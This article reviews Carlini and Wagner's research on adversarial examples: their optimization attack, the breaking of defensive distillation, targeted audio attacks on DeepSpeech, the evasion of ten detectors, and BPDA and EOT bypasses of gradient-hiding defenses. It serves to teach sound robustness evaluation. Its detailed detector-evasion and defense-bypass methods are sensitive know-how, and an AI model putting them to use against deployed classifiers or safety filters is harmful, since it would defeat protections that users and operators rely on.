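# Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's Berkeley research on adversarial robustness: attacks, broken defenses and evaluation standards

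## Adversarial examples and the question Carlini and Wagner asked

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program labels most of its training examples correctly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that someone who knows the network can make it assign an image to a different class by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount so that a model gets it wrong.

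Between 2016 and 2018, Nicholas Carlini, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and his supervisor David Wagner wrote a series of papers on whether proposed defenses against adversarial examples worked. Most did not, and the methods the two used to show this have shaped how researchers test defenses since, including those for language models.

The weakness matters wherever somebody gains from a classifier's mistake. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) gave the example of software that classifies files as malicious or harmless. The software fails at its purpose if an attacker can make small edits to a malicious file so that it still works but passes as harmless.

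Carlini and Wagner regarded defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the outputs of a first, as the strongest defense. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes.

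A fall from about 95% to 0.5% could mean that the new training had removed nearly all the adversarial examples near the test images, or that they were still there and the attack could no longer find them. Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank the gradients, which attackers use to guide their search, by a factor of 10³⁰. That result is compatible with either explanation, and in 2016 nobody had a reliable way to tell the two apart. When Carlini and Wagner presented their work in 2017, they could list 24 papers on defenses, and they built the talk around how to evaluate whether such a defense is effective.

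### Targets and distances

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier picks a specific wrong class that the attacker chose in advance, such as "hummingbird" for a photograph of a dog, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner worked with targeted attacks because anyone who can run one against every wrong class can produce an untargeted attack by keeping the result closest to the original input. Some targets are much harder than others (a handwritten 7 is difficult to pass off as a 6), so they reported results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest.

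"Slightly" also has to be defined with a number. The change to an input is called the perturbation, and its size is the distortion. Most of the early work measured distortion in one of three ways. For example, an image of four pixels might have the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white. If an attacker raises the first pixel to 0.5 and lowers the third to 0.1, the changes are 0.3, 0, −0.4 and 0.

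- The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, here 2. In a color image a pixel counts once, however many of its color values differ.
- The L2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean size of the change, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel value, here 0.4.

The choice of distance determines which changes count as small. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If an attacker turns one black pixel white, all three distances equal 1. If the attacker instead shifts every pixel by 0.1, the L0 distance is 784 and the L2 distance is 2.8, but the L-infinity distance is only 0.1. A defense against the first kind of change may not help against the second. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that none of these distances matches human eyesight very well. They used all three because earlier researchers had, and because the case for distillation relied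 on two of them.

### What the attacker knows

A claim that a model is secure is incomplete unless it specifies what kind of attacker it assumes. Security researchers do this with a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. Carlini and Wagner assumed a white-box attacker, who has complete access to the network, including its design and all its weights, and who also knows any defense in use. In a 2018 talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner said that the threat model must assume the attacker has read the paper describing the defense.

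Real attackers seldom have a model's weights, but they can often manage without them because of transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. Transfer happens between networks with different training data, and even between a neural network and a different kind of classifier. An attacker who can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs can therefore train a substitute model on those outputs, use full knowledge of the substitute to make adversarial examples, and send them to the original system. Cryptographers have an older reason for assuming that the attacker knows the system, which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Designs leak, so a system that depends on keeping its design secret is not very safe.

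White-box access lets the attacker read the classifier's internal scores as well as its final answer. Just before its final output, the network produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 20, 10 and 0 become 0.99995 and two numbers very close to zero. In the second case, an attacker who watches only the probabilities will see almost no difference when a pixel changes, even though the logits still change.

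### Searching with the gradient

Training works by gradient descent. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased a little. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process.

An attacker can also use gradient descent on the input, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels instead. The attacker writes a loss that is small when the network chooses the target class; the simplest one in Carlini and Wagner's talk was 1 minus the probability of the target. The gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The attacker moves each pixel a little in that direction, keeps all values between 0 and 1 so that the result is still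 an image, and repeats until the label changes. Adding the distortion to the loss makes the search favor small changes. Carlini and Wagner presented this as their first insight, reasoning that because gradient descent is very good at training networks, it could also be used to break them.

A simplified case shows why a small change can be enough. Suppose the gap between the right class's score and a wrong class's score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, and each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by 0.1 mostly cancels out and typically shifts the gap by about 0.14. If every pixel moves by the same 0.1 but in whichever direction shrinks the gap, the effects add up to a shift of 3.92. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), proposed that real networks behave enough like a weighted sum to be vulnerable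 in the same way.

Their fast gradient sign method, the typical quick attack of the time, takes a single step, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where x is the image, J is the loss for the correct label and ε is the amount by which every pixel changes. It needs only one gradient computation per image, and in one of their tests it made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Defenders could also call it as a ready-made function, documented in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still compares it with a stronger attack for students.

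### Upper bounds, lower bounds and failed attacks

Every image has some smallest distortion, r, at which an adversarial example exists. The larger r is, the more robust the model is at that image. Researchers can't measure r by checking every possible image because there are far too many, so they have to bound it from above and below.

An attack that finds an adversarial example at a distance of 1.8 shows that r is at most 1.8, an upper bound on robustness. A proof that no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the label shows that r is at least 0.3, a lower bound. An attack that searches out to 1.8 and finds nothing establishes neither bound. r may be larger than 1.8, or there may be an adversarial example at 0.5 in a direction the attack never tried.

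Results from the fast gradient sign method show how misleading the second possibility can be. Carlini and Wagner ran it on an undefended MNIST network, with a random target for each image and whatever ε worked best. It reached the target for 42% of the images. Their own attack, using the same L-infinity distance measure, reached it for every image, with less distortion on average. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, the fast gradient sign method succeeded for 2% of images and their attack for 100%. An evaluator who used only the fast gradient sign method, and took its failures as evidence of robustness, would have wrongly concluded that two ordinary networks had some protection against attack.

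The same reasoning applies to percentages. If an attack succeeds 0.45% of the time, then at least 0.45% of attempts can succeed, but a better attack could succeed much more often. Researchers often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly under attack within a stated distortion limit. The true robust accuracy can be no higher than the measured figure and may be far lower.

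Proofs would avoid the problem, but Carlini and Wagner judged them substantially harder to carry out in practice, and every attempt up to then had needed approximations. The case for most defenses therefore rested on failed attacks, and the strength of that evidence depends on who was attacking and how hard they tried. A failed attack is some evidence that a defense works if the attack reliably succeeds elsewhere and the people running it know the defense and want to break it. Trust in widely used ciphers has grown in much this way. The evidence is much weaker when the defense's own designers run a generic attack and stop there. Athalye and colleagues told their audience in 2018 that the purpose of an evaluation is to try to show that the defense is wrong, and to fail. They also quoted the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's remark that anyone, even a clueless amateur, can create an algorithm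 that he himself can't break.

### The researchers and their papers

Wagner, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, came to machine learning from that tradition, having worked on cryptography, software security and electronic voting. CITRIS's *Professor David Wagner* notes that he helped design a finalist in the US government's competition to choose a cipher as the Advanced Encryption Standard. That finalist was Twofish, on which Schneier also worked. Dark Reading's *David Wagner* lists security for generative AI among his current subjects. He now builds defenses in that area, and the references in *DefenseComposer* (2026) include several he co-wrote against prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in text that a language model will read.

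Carlini finished his doctorate under Wagner in 2018 and joined Google Brain, which later merged into Google DeepMind, where he continued to study adversarial robustness. In a 2019 talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, he counted several hundred papers proposing defenses and said that most such defenses were quickly broken. In March 2025 he announced in *Career Update* that he was leaving for the AI company Anthropic, initially for a year. He was still there in April 2026, when Risky Business interviewed him about using AI to find and exploit software vulnerabilities (*Feature Interview*, 2026). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defenses, including two of Wagner's prompt injection defenses.

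Anish Athalye, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the first author of the 2018 paper on defenses that hide the gradient.

Carlini and Wagner's work together on attacks against machine learning began with speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, written with colleagues at Berkeley and Georgetown University, they produced sounds that a speech recognizer takes for a command and a person does not recognize as speech; a video playing such a sound might make a nearby phone open a malicious web page. The recognizers in question used older statistical techniques, for the most part, and Carlini and Wagner later noted that these sounds are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, since they do not resemble any original input. Their main joint papers of the period, by year of first release, are:

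- 2016: *Hidden Voice Commands*
- 2016: *Defensive Distillation Is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short first attack on that defense
- 2016: *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017
- 2017: *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, on ten detection methods
- 2017: *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" Are Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*
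- 2018: *Audio Adversarial Examples*, on speech recognition by neural networks
- 2018: *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, with Athalye

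## Measuring robustness with a strong attack: images and speech

An attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness, so the best attack for measuring it finds the smallest input change that fools the model. The attack that Carlini and Wagner released in 2016 searches for that change directly. It takes thousands of small steps per image, while the fast gradient sign method takes one.

### The attack step by step

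The attacker starts with an image x and a target class t, and wants the smallest perturbation δ for which x + δ is still a valid image and the classifier assigns it to t. Gradient descent can't use the last condition as it stands, because the classifier's answer stays the same until it suddenly switches. Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition with a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier picks t. The attacker then minimizes

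distance(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

where the constant c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the original.

They tried seven versions of f and settled on one that uses the logits. If Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i for the altered image x′, then

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

The inner difference is the strongest other class's lead over the target. Suppose an image of a 7 has a logit of 9 for "7" and 4 for "2", and the attacker wants a 2. Then f is 5, and it falls as the attacker changes pixels to narrow the gap. With κ at 0, the usual setting, f stops falling once the logit for "2" equals the highest other logit, and after that the search can only improve by shrinking the distortion. With κ at 20, f keeps falling until "2" leads by 20. This produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which is more distorted but more likely to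 fool other models.

Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy, the standard training loss. On MNIST with random targets, it gave an average L2 distortion of 4.35, against 3.47 for a loss based on the logits. Three of the versions that used softmax probabilities did worse still and reached the target only 44% to 55% of the time. Carlini and Wagner explain that no single value of c suits these losses. Between the original image and the adversarial example, the target's logit rises in nearly a straight line, but its probability stays close to zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial example. A c large enough to move the search away from the original image is therefore about a million times too large by the end, when the search should be reducing distance.

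Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker ensures this by adjusting a variable w for each pixel and setting the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1). Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel. Clipping the pixels instead can leave the search stuck, because the gradient is zero for a pixel that has gone far past the limit. In the experiments, the method of keeping pixels in range mattered much less than the choice of f.

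The best c is usually the smallest one that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. The program finds c by binary search, trying a smaller value after a success and a larger one after a failure, for 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. It then rounds every pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can store. Rounding can undo such small changes, so the program adjusts single pixels where necessary until the attack works again.

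This is the L2 version. L0 distance has no useful gradient, so the attacker runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails. The gradient of L-infinity distance depends only on the largest change, so the attacker penalizes every change above a limit and keeps lowering the limit.

Under L0 and L2, the new attacks needed 2 to 10 times less distortion than the best earlier ones. The leading L0 method was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which uses gradients to choose pixels two at a time. Its better variant changed an average of 45 pixels in an MNIST image, compared with 16 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. Under L-infinity the improvement was smaller. An iterated version of the fast gradient sign method came close on MNIST (a distortion of 0.19 against 0.16) and did slightly better on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets (0.0078 against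 0.0092). The new L2 and L-infinity attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image, which is acceptable for an evaluator. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes Carlini and Wagner's attack as a stronger benchmark than the fast gradient sign method, though one that needs more computation.

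### Why distillation seemed to work

Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network into a small one. The defensive version keeps the size the same and changes the softmax, dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before computing probabilities. A high temperature pushes the probabilities closer together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 100.
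2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities. An image with the label "7" might now get 80% for 7 and 20% for 1.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on those probabilities, again at temperature 100.
4. Put the second network into use with the temperature set back to 1.

The softer labels were meant to keep the network from overfitting and to smooth out the blind spots where adversarial examples lie. Early tests were encouraging. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the fast gradient sign method fooled an ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time and a distilled one less than 1.5% of the time.

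The last step causes the problem. During training, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to make them about a hundred times larger, and they stay that large when the division is removed for use. In a short note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

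A hypothetical example with round numbers shows what this does to the gradient. If the logits of two classes differ by 5, the lower-scoring class has a probability p of about 0.0067, and the softmax gradient, p(1 − p), is about 0.0066, which is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 widens the gap to 500 and shrinks p to about 10⁻²¹⁷, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold, about 10⁻⁴⁵. The computer stores both the probability and the gradient as zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. If the attacker divides the logits by 100 before the softmax, the gap returns to 5 and the gradient becomes usable again. The division never changes which class has the highest score, so any input that fools the rescaled network also fools the original.

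Researchers call this condition gradient masking. The gradients no longer help the attacker, but adversarial examples still exist. Papernot and colleagues had tested their defense with a variant of the saliency map attack that relied on the softmax output, so the gradient it followed was zero. A variant that uses the logits also fails, because it treats a change in any logit as equally important, even when the class scores too low for the change to matter. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant changes. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T, and they said they could not explain why.

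### Testing distillation again

In their short note, Carlini and Wagner repaired the saliency map attack by dividing the logits by the temperature T and making two smaller changes. Against a network distilled at temperature 100, the original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time and the repaired one succeeded 96.4% of the time, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the repaired attack succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels. They conceded that this comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

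The full attack needed no special repair, because it works with logits from the start. It reached the target on 100% of images under all three distances. That figure proves little by itself, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was, and anybody can turn a 7 into a 2 by redrawing it. The distances are more informative. These are the averages for random targets:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
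|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation provides only marginal value. This seems right for MNIST but slightly understates the benefit for CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distortion rose by about 80% and the L-infinity distortion by nearly as much. The gain is still tiny in absolute terms. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and an L2 distortion of 0.60 spread evenly over them changes each by less than 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, compared with about 1.5 steps before. The figures are also only upper bounds on the distortion needed, so a better attack might narrow the gap. Distillation may well have made the CIFAR-10 network somewhat harder to fool, but far less than a fall in attack success from 87.89% to 5.11% suggests.

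A second experiment tested whether higher temperatures make networks more robust. In the original work, attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at temperature 5 and 0.5% at temperature 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and saw the same decline when they used the older attack. With their own L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and average distortion was −0.05, so raising the temperature made the older attack fail more often without increasing the distortion their attack needed.

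Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using its gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on another network. Between two ordinary networks, each trained on half the data, transfer rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ and reached nearly 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was distilled, it took κ = 40 to reach 100%. Distillation made transfer harder, but an attacker could overcome this by raising κ. They recommended this transfer test for any new defense because it works even when the defense blocks gradients completely.

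Several of the inventors of defensive distillation reported much the same result in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained an undistilled substitute on a distilled network's outputs and attacked the substitute with the fast gradient sign method. The resulting images fooled the distilled network regardless of its temperature, though the same method failed when they used it directly on the distilled network.

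### The reply from distillation's authors

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the defense in both ways and attributed the success of the direct attack to gradient masking. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds an "outlier" class for suspicious inputs. To make the training labels, they run the first network about 20 times on each image, randomly switching off some of its neurons, and measure how much the logits vary. The more the logits vary, the more of the label goes to the outlier class. At the setting they chose, the most uncertain training image gets a label of 90% outlier and 10% correct class. The second network trains on these labels, with an added penalty meant to help against very small perturbations.

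On MNIST, the new version classified 97.28% of unaltered images correctly and flagged fewer than 1% as outliers. An undefended network classified 98.41% correctly. The new version handled a large fraction of the adversarial examples from two older attacks when the L2 distortion was below 4. It still had a gap for κ between 2 and 2.5 against an optimization attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. Attacks that transferred from other networks did about as well as direct ones, which is some evidence that the new version does not merely mask gradients.

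This is a better evaluation than the first one, but Papernot and McDaniel, who designed the defense, ran it themselves on a single easy dataset and called it preliminary. No independent test of the new version seems to have followed. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites the Carlini-Wagner attack's success against distillation, and it considers adversarial training (training on adversarial examples generated during training), randomized smoothing and formal verification the most promising defenses. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still describes the original defense with the success rates from 2015.

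### From pictures to speech

These earlier results all concerned images, and Carlini and Wagner wanted to know which of them were true of neural networks in general. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), they attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech. They aimed to alter any recording slightly so that DeepSpeech would transcribe it as a sentence they chose.

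Transcription is harder to attack than classification because there is no short list of possible answers. DeepSpeech splits the audio into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. A decoder turns the frames into text by merging repeated symbols and removing blanks, so that c, c, a, blank, t, t becomes "cat". Many sequences produce the same text, and the attacker doesn't know in advance which frame should hold which letter.

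Developers face the same problem when they train such a network, and they solve it with the CTC loss (connectionist temporal classification). It adds up the probabilities of all the frame sequences that reduce to the desired phrase and takes the negative logarithm. For example, if two frames each have a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for a blank, three sequences produce the text "a": a then a, a then blank, and blank then a. Their probabilities are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.24, which add up to 0.84, so the loss is about 0.17. Because the loss has a gradient, an attacker can use it in place of f. In their talk on *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner called this the only necessary change from images, then showed a slide with the many practical details they had left out. One was adding random noise during the search so that the result still works after rounding to 16-bit audio.

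Carlini and Wagner measured distortion by comparing the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the recording, in decibels. This is the L-infinity distance on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth of the recording's, and at −40 dB it is a hundredth. Minimizing the largest change directly works badly, as it does with images, so they minimized the squared L2 size of the perturbation plus c times the CTC loss while keeping the peak under a limit. They then lowered the limit and repeated the search until it failed.

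They ran the attack on 100 recordings with 10 randomly chosen target phrases each, and counted an attempt as successful only if the transcript matched the target exactly. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The average distortion was −31 dB, which means the peak amplitude of the added noise was about 3% of the original recording's. In one example from the talk, DeepSpeech transcribed an altered recording of "most of them were staring quietly at the big table" as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

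A second stage made the perturbations quieter. The CTC loss has the same flaw as cross-entropy on images, in that it keeps rewarding letters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the network already outputs "ABCX", the search spends effort making the A more like an A. Carlini and Wagner therefore took the frame-by-frame sequence that the first stage had found, fixed it as the new target, and gave each frame its own loss:

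max( max over t′ ≠ t of y(t′) − y(t), 0 )

where t is the character wanted in that frame and y is the network's score for each character. (The formula printed in the paper appears to have its sign reversed; this form matches the image attack.) Each frame also has its own constant c, because some characters are harder to produce than others. Average distortion fell to −38 dB, but with a catch. The improved examples reliably work only against a greedy decoder, which takes the likeliest character in every frame. A beam search decoder, which weighs many sequences at once, often gives text close to the target without matching it exactly.

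The method also worked on sounds that contain no speech. Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech transcribe five-second clips of classical music as chosen sentences at about −20 dB, though this took four times as many gradient steps. Making DeepSpeech output nothing was easier and took less than −45 dB. At about −18 dB, they could produce 50 characters per second, the most DeepSpeech can output. The fast gradient sign method could spoil a transcript but could not produce a chosen one. Its single step lowered the loss at first and then stopped helping, because speech networks are much less linear than image classifiers. An evaluator who relied on this method would misjudge robustness even more with speech than with images.

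### Playing the sound through a loudspeaker

The 2018 examples worked only as audio files. They failed when Carlini and Wagner played them through a speaker and recorded them with a microphone, and the two acknowledged that this limited the real-world threat. They could make examples that survived artificial noise or MP3 compression, but these needed 10 to 15 dB more distortion.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, got DeepSpeech to transcribe hidden phrases from music played aloud. They restricted the perturbation to frequencies that ordinary equipment handles well, and simulated background noise and 615 recorded room echoes during the search. The attack succeeded every time, both from a loudspeaker half a meter away and over FM radio. However, they tested only three short phrases, such as "open the door", in two music clips, and the perturbations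 were much louder, with almost as much power as the music in the worst case. Between 32% and 56% of listeners noticed something odd, although none made out the hidden words.

The original attack was also easier to hear than the 2018 paper's description, "nearly inaudible", suggests. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) asked listeners whether clips contained any background noise. Listeners said yes for 19% of clean recordings and 66% of those made with the 2018 method. Qin and colleagues reduced the figure to 23% by hiding the perturbation under louder sounds at nearby frequencies, where the ear can't pick it up. Their attack still produced every target sentence on Lingvo, a newer recognizer.

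Making adversarial audio that still worked when played in a room was harder. In simulated rooms, the 2018 attack never succeeded, while a version designed to handle echoes produced the full target sentence about 63% to 65% of the time. That rate is high for these conditions, since Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary sentences perfectly in the same rooms. When Qin and colleagues also tried to hide the perturbation, success fell to about 50% and listeners heard noise in 83% of the clips. They did not get the attack to work fully in a real room.

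Later work has made progress on distance and unfamiliar rooms. *Imperio* (2019) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the room, against Kaldi, a recognizer that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) cites work that succeeded at up to 6 meters without a line of sight. Such attacks are still difficult to hide from listeners, and Protopopov (2026) writes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically hear them.

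Current speech models remain vulnerable. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies perturbations that suppress the output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, and notes that most attacks still need a separate perturbation for each recording. Carlini and Wagner had left open whether adversarial audio examples transfer between models. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that examples made on a small Whisper model also fool larger and smaller versions and two speech models of a different design, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The altered speech caused substantial transcription errors without sounding noticeably worse. Causing errors is easier, though, than making the recognizer write a sentence the attacker chose.

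## Testing defenses that detect attacks or hide the gradient

Many early defenses tried to make a network classify adversarial examples correctly, but most failed. By 2017 several research groups had turned to the apparently easier task of detecting adversarial examples and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject.

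### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack against each detector, varying how much the attacker knew:

- An unaware attacker makes adversarial examples for the classifier alone and doesn't know that a detector exists.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector, including its weights, and looks for an image that gets past both the classifier and the detector. This is an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs after the defense is fully specified and with knowledge of it.
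- A partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute and relies on transfer.

Any useful detector should stop the unaware attacker, but six of the ten detectors did significantly worse at this than their designers believed, partly because the designers had tested them against weak attacks. For example, a detector that reads the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the images made with their own attack, and it rejected 28% of ordinary images.

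A detector by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues did much better on MNIST. They made an adversarial example from every training image, then trained a new network on the originals and the altered copies, with an eleventh class for "adversarial". This network caught 98.5% of the attacks that were made without knowledge of the detector.

A fully informed attacker can treat the eleven-class network as an ordinary classifier and target one of the ten digits, because an image labeled "2" is not labeled "adversarial". This attack succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. A partly informed attacker with separate training data succeeded 98% of the time, with 4% more distortion than the same attack needed on undefended networks. The network had learned to recognize the adversarial examples that one procedure produces, but it missed others that were almost as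 close to the original images.

If the detector is a separate network, the attacker first has to merge it with the classifier. Carlini and Wagner kept the classifier's logits for the ten digits and gave the "adversarial" class a score of (D + 1) times the highest of them, where D is the detector's raw score and is positive when the detector flags the input. If the highest logit is 9, the "adversarial" class scores 13.5 when D is 0.5, which is above every digit, and 4.5 when D is −0.5, which is below the top digit. The usual attack on the merged function succeeded every time against a second MNIST detector, at an average distortion of 2.31.

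### When the obvious attack fails

The same approach failed at first against a detector by Reuben Feinman and colleagues. Like the revised version of defensive distillation, their detector runs the network repeatedly with some neurons switched off at random. It flags the image if the answers vary too much. The detector caught 60% of the attacks on the merged function. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the measure of variation, which used probabilities instead of logits, like the weaker losses in their 2016 tests.

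They then averaged the usual attack loss over many randomly thinned copies of the network. If every copy predicts the target class, the detector detects no disagreement. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector withstood a fully informed attacker more than half the time.

This detector did make attacks harder. The average distortion needed to evade it rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, enough for people to begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

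Some of the other detectors relied on peculiarities of MNIST. One used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to pick up faint values in the border pixels of adversarial examples. Those pixels are almost always zero in real MNIST images because the digits are centered on a blank background. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Another detector checked whether an image resembled the training images of its class in the network's last hidden layer. Evading it on MNIST required raising the distortion to 3.81, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial example looked more typical than the original image 80% of the time.

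Carlini and Wagner counted five detectors that added no robustness against a fully informed attacker, three that added a little, and two that helped only on simple data. Seven of the ten had no public code, so the researchers rebuilt those, and a few results may partly reflect differences from the originals. For instance, they found the inner-layer detector very difficult to train. Such differences matter less for the informed attacks, which succeeded even against detectors that worked as their designers had described.

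### Three ways to hide a gradient

Defensive distillation masked its gradients as a side effect of training. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defense's design. They described three kinds and a way to bypass each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful slope. For example, some defenses round each pixel to a few levels to try to erase small perturbations. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, since a tiny change in the pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value. A program computes the gradient by working backward from the network's scores to the pixels and multiplying the slopes of all the steps, so a single slope of zero makes the whole product zero.

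The remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces it with a similar function that has a usable slope. For rounding, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1.

Suppose a defense rounds a pixel to the nearest tenth, and the right class leads by 4r − 1.8, where r is the rounded value. A pixel of 0.52 rounds to 0.5, so the lead is 0.2. The true gradient is zero, but BPDA gives 4, so the attacker darkens the pixel. Steps of 0.02 take it to 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 without changing the lead. At 0.44 it rounds to 0.4, the lead becomes −0.2 and the label changes.

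The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defense and useless against another.

Stochastic gradients come from defenses that randomly change the image or the network each time they classify something. A gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. If brightening a pixel helps the attacker by 3 under one draw and hurts by 1 under another, equally likely draw, it helps by 1 on average. With Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye had helped develop in 2017, the attacker averages the gradients from several draws at every step and uses the result to change the image.

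One defense of this kind resizes the image by a random amount and pads it with zeros at a random position. The designers attacked it using a small fixed set of the 12,528 combinations of size and position, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and called an attack over many more "computationally impossible". EOT doesn't need to try every combination, and it cut accuracy to zero. *NIPS2017 adv challenge defense*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, describes an entry that combined this randomization with adversarial training and came second in a 2017 defense competition.

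Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop of computation before it classifies the image. The gradient through the loop is a product of the derivatives of its steps. Multiplying by 0.5 a hundred times gives about 10⁻³⁰, and multiplying by 1.5 a hundred times gives about 4 × 10¹⁷. The attacker can get around this by reparameterization, which means searching over a different set of variables to avoid differentiating through the loop.

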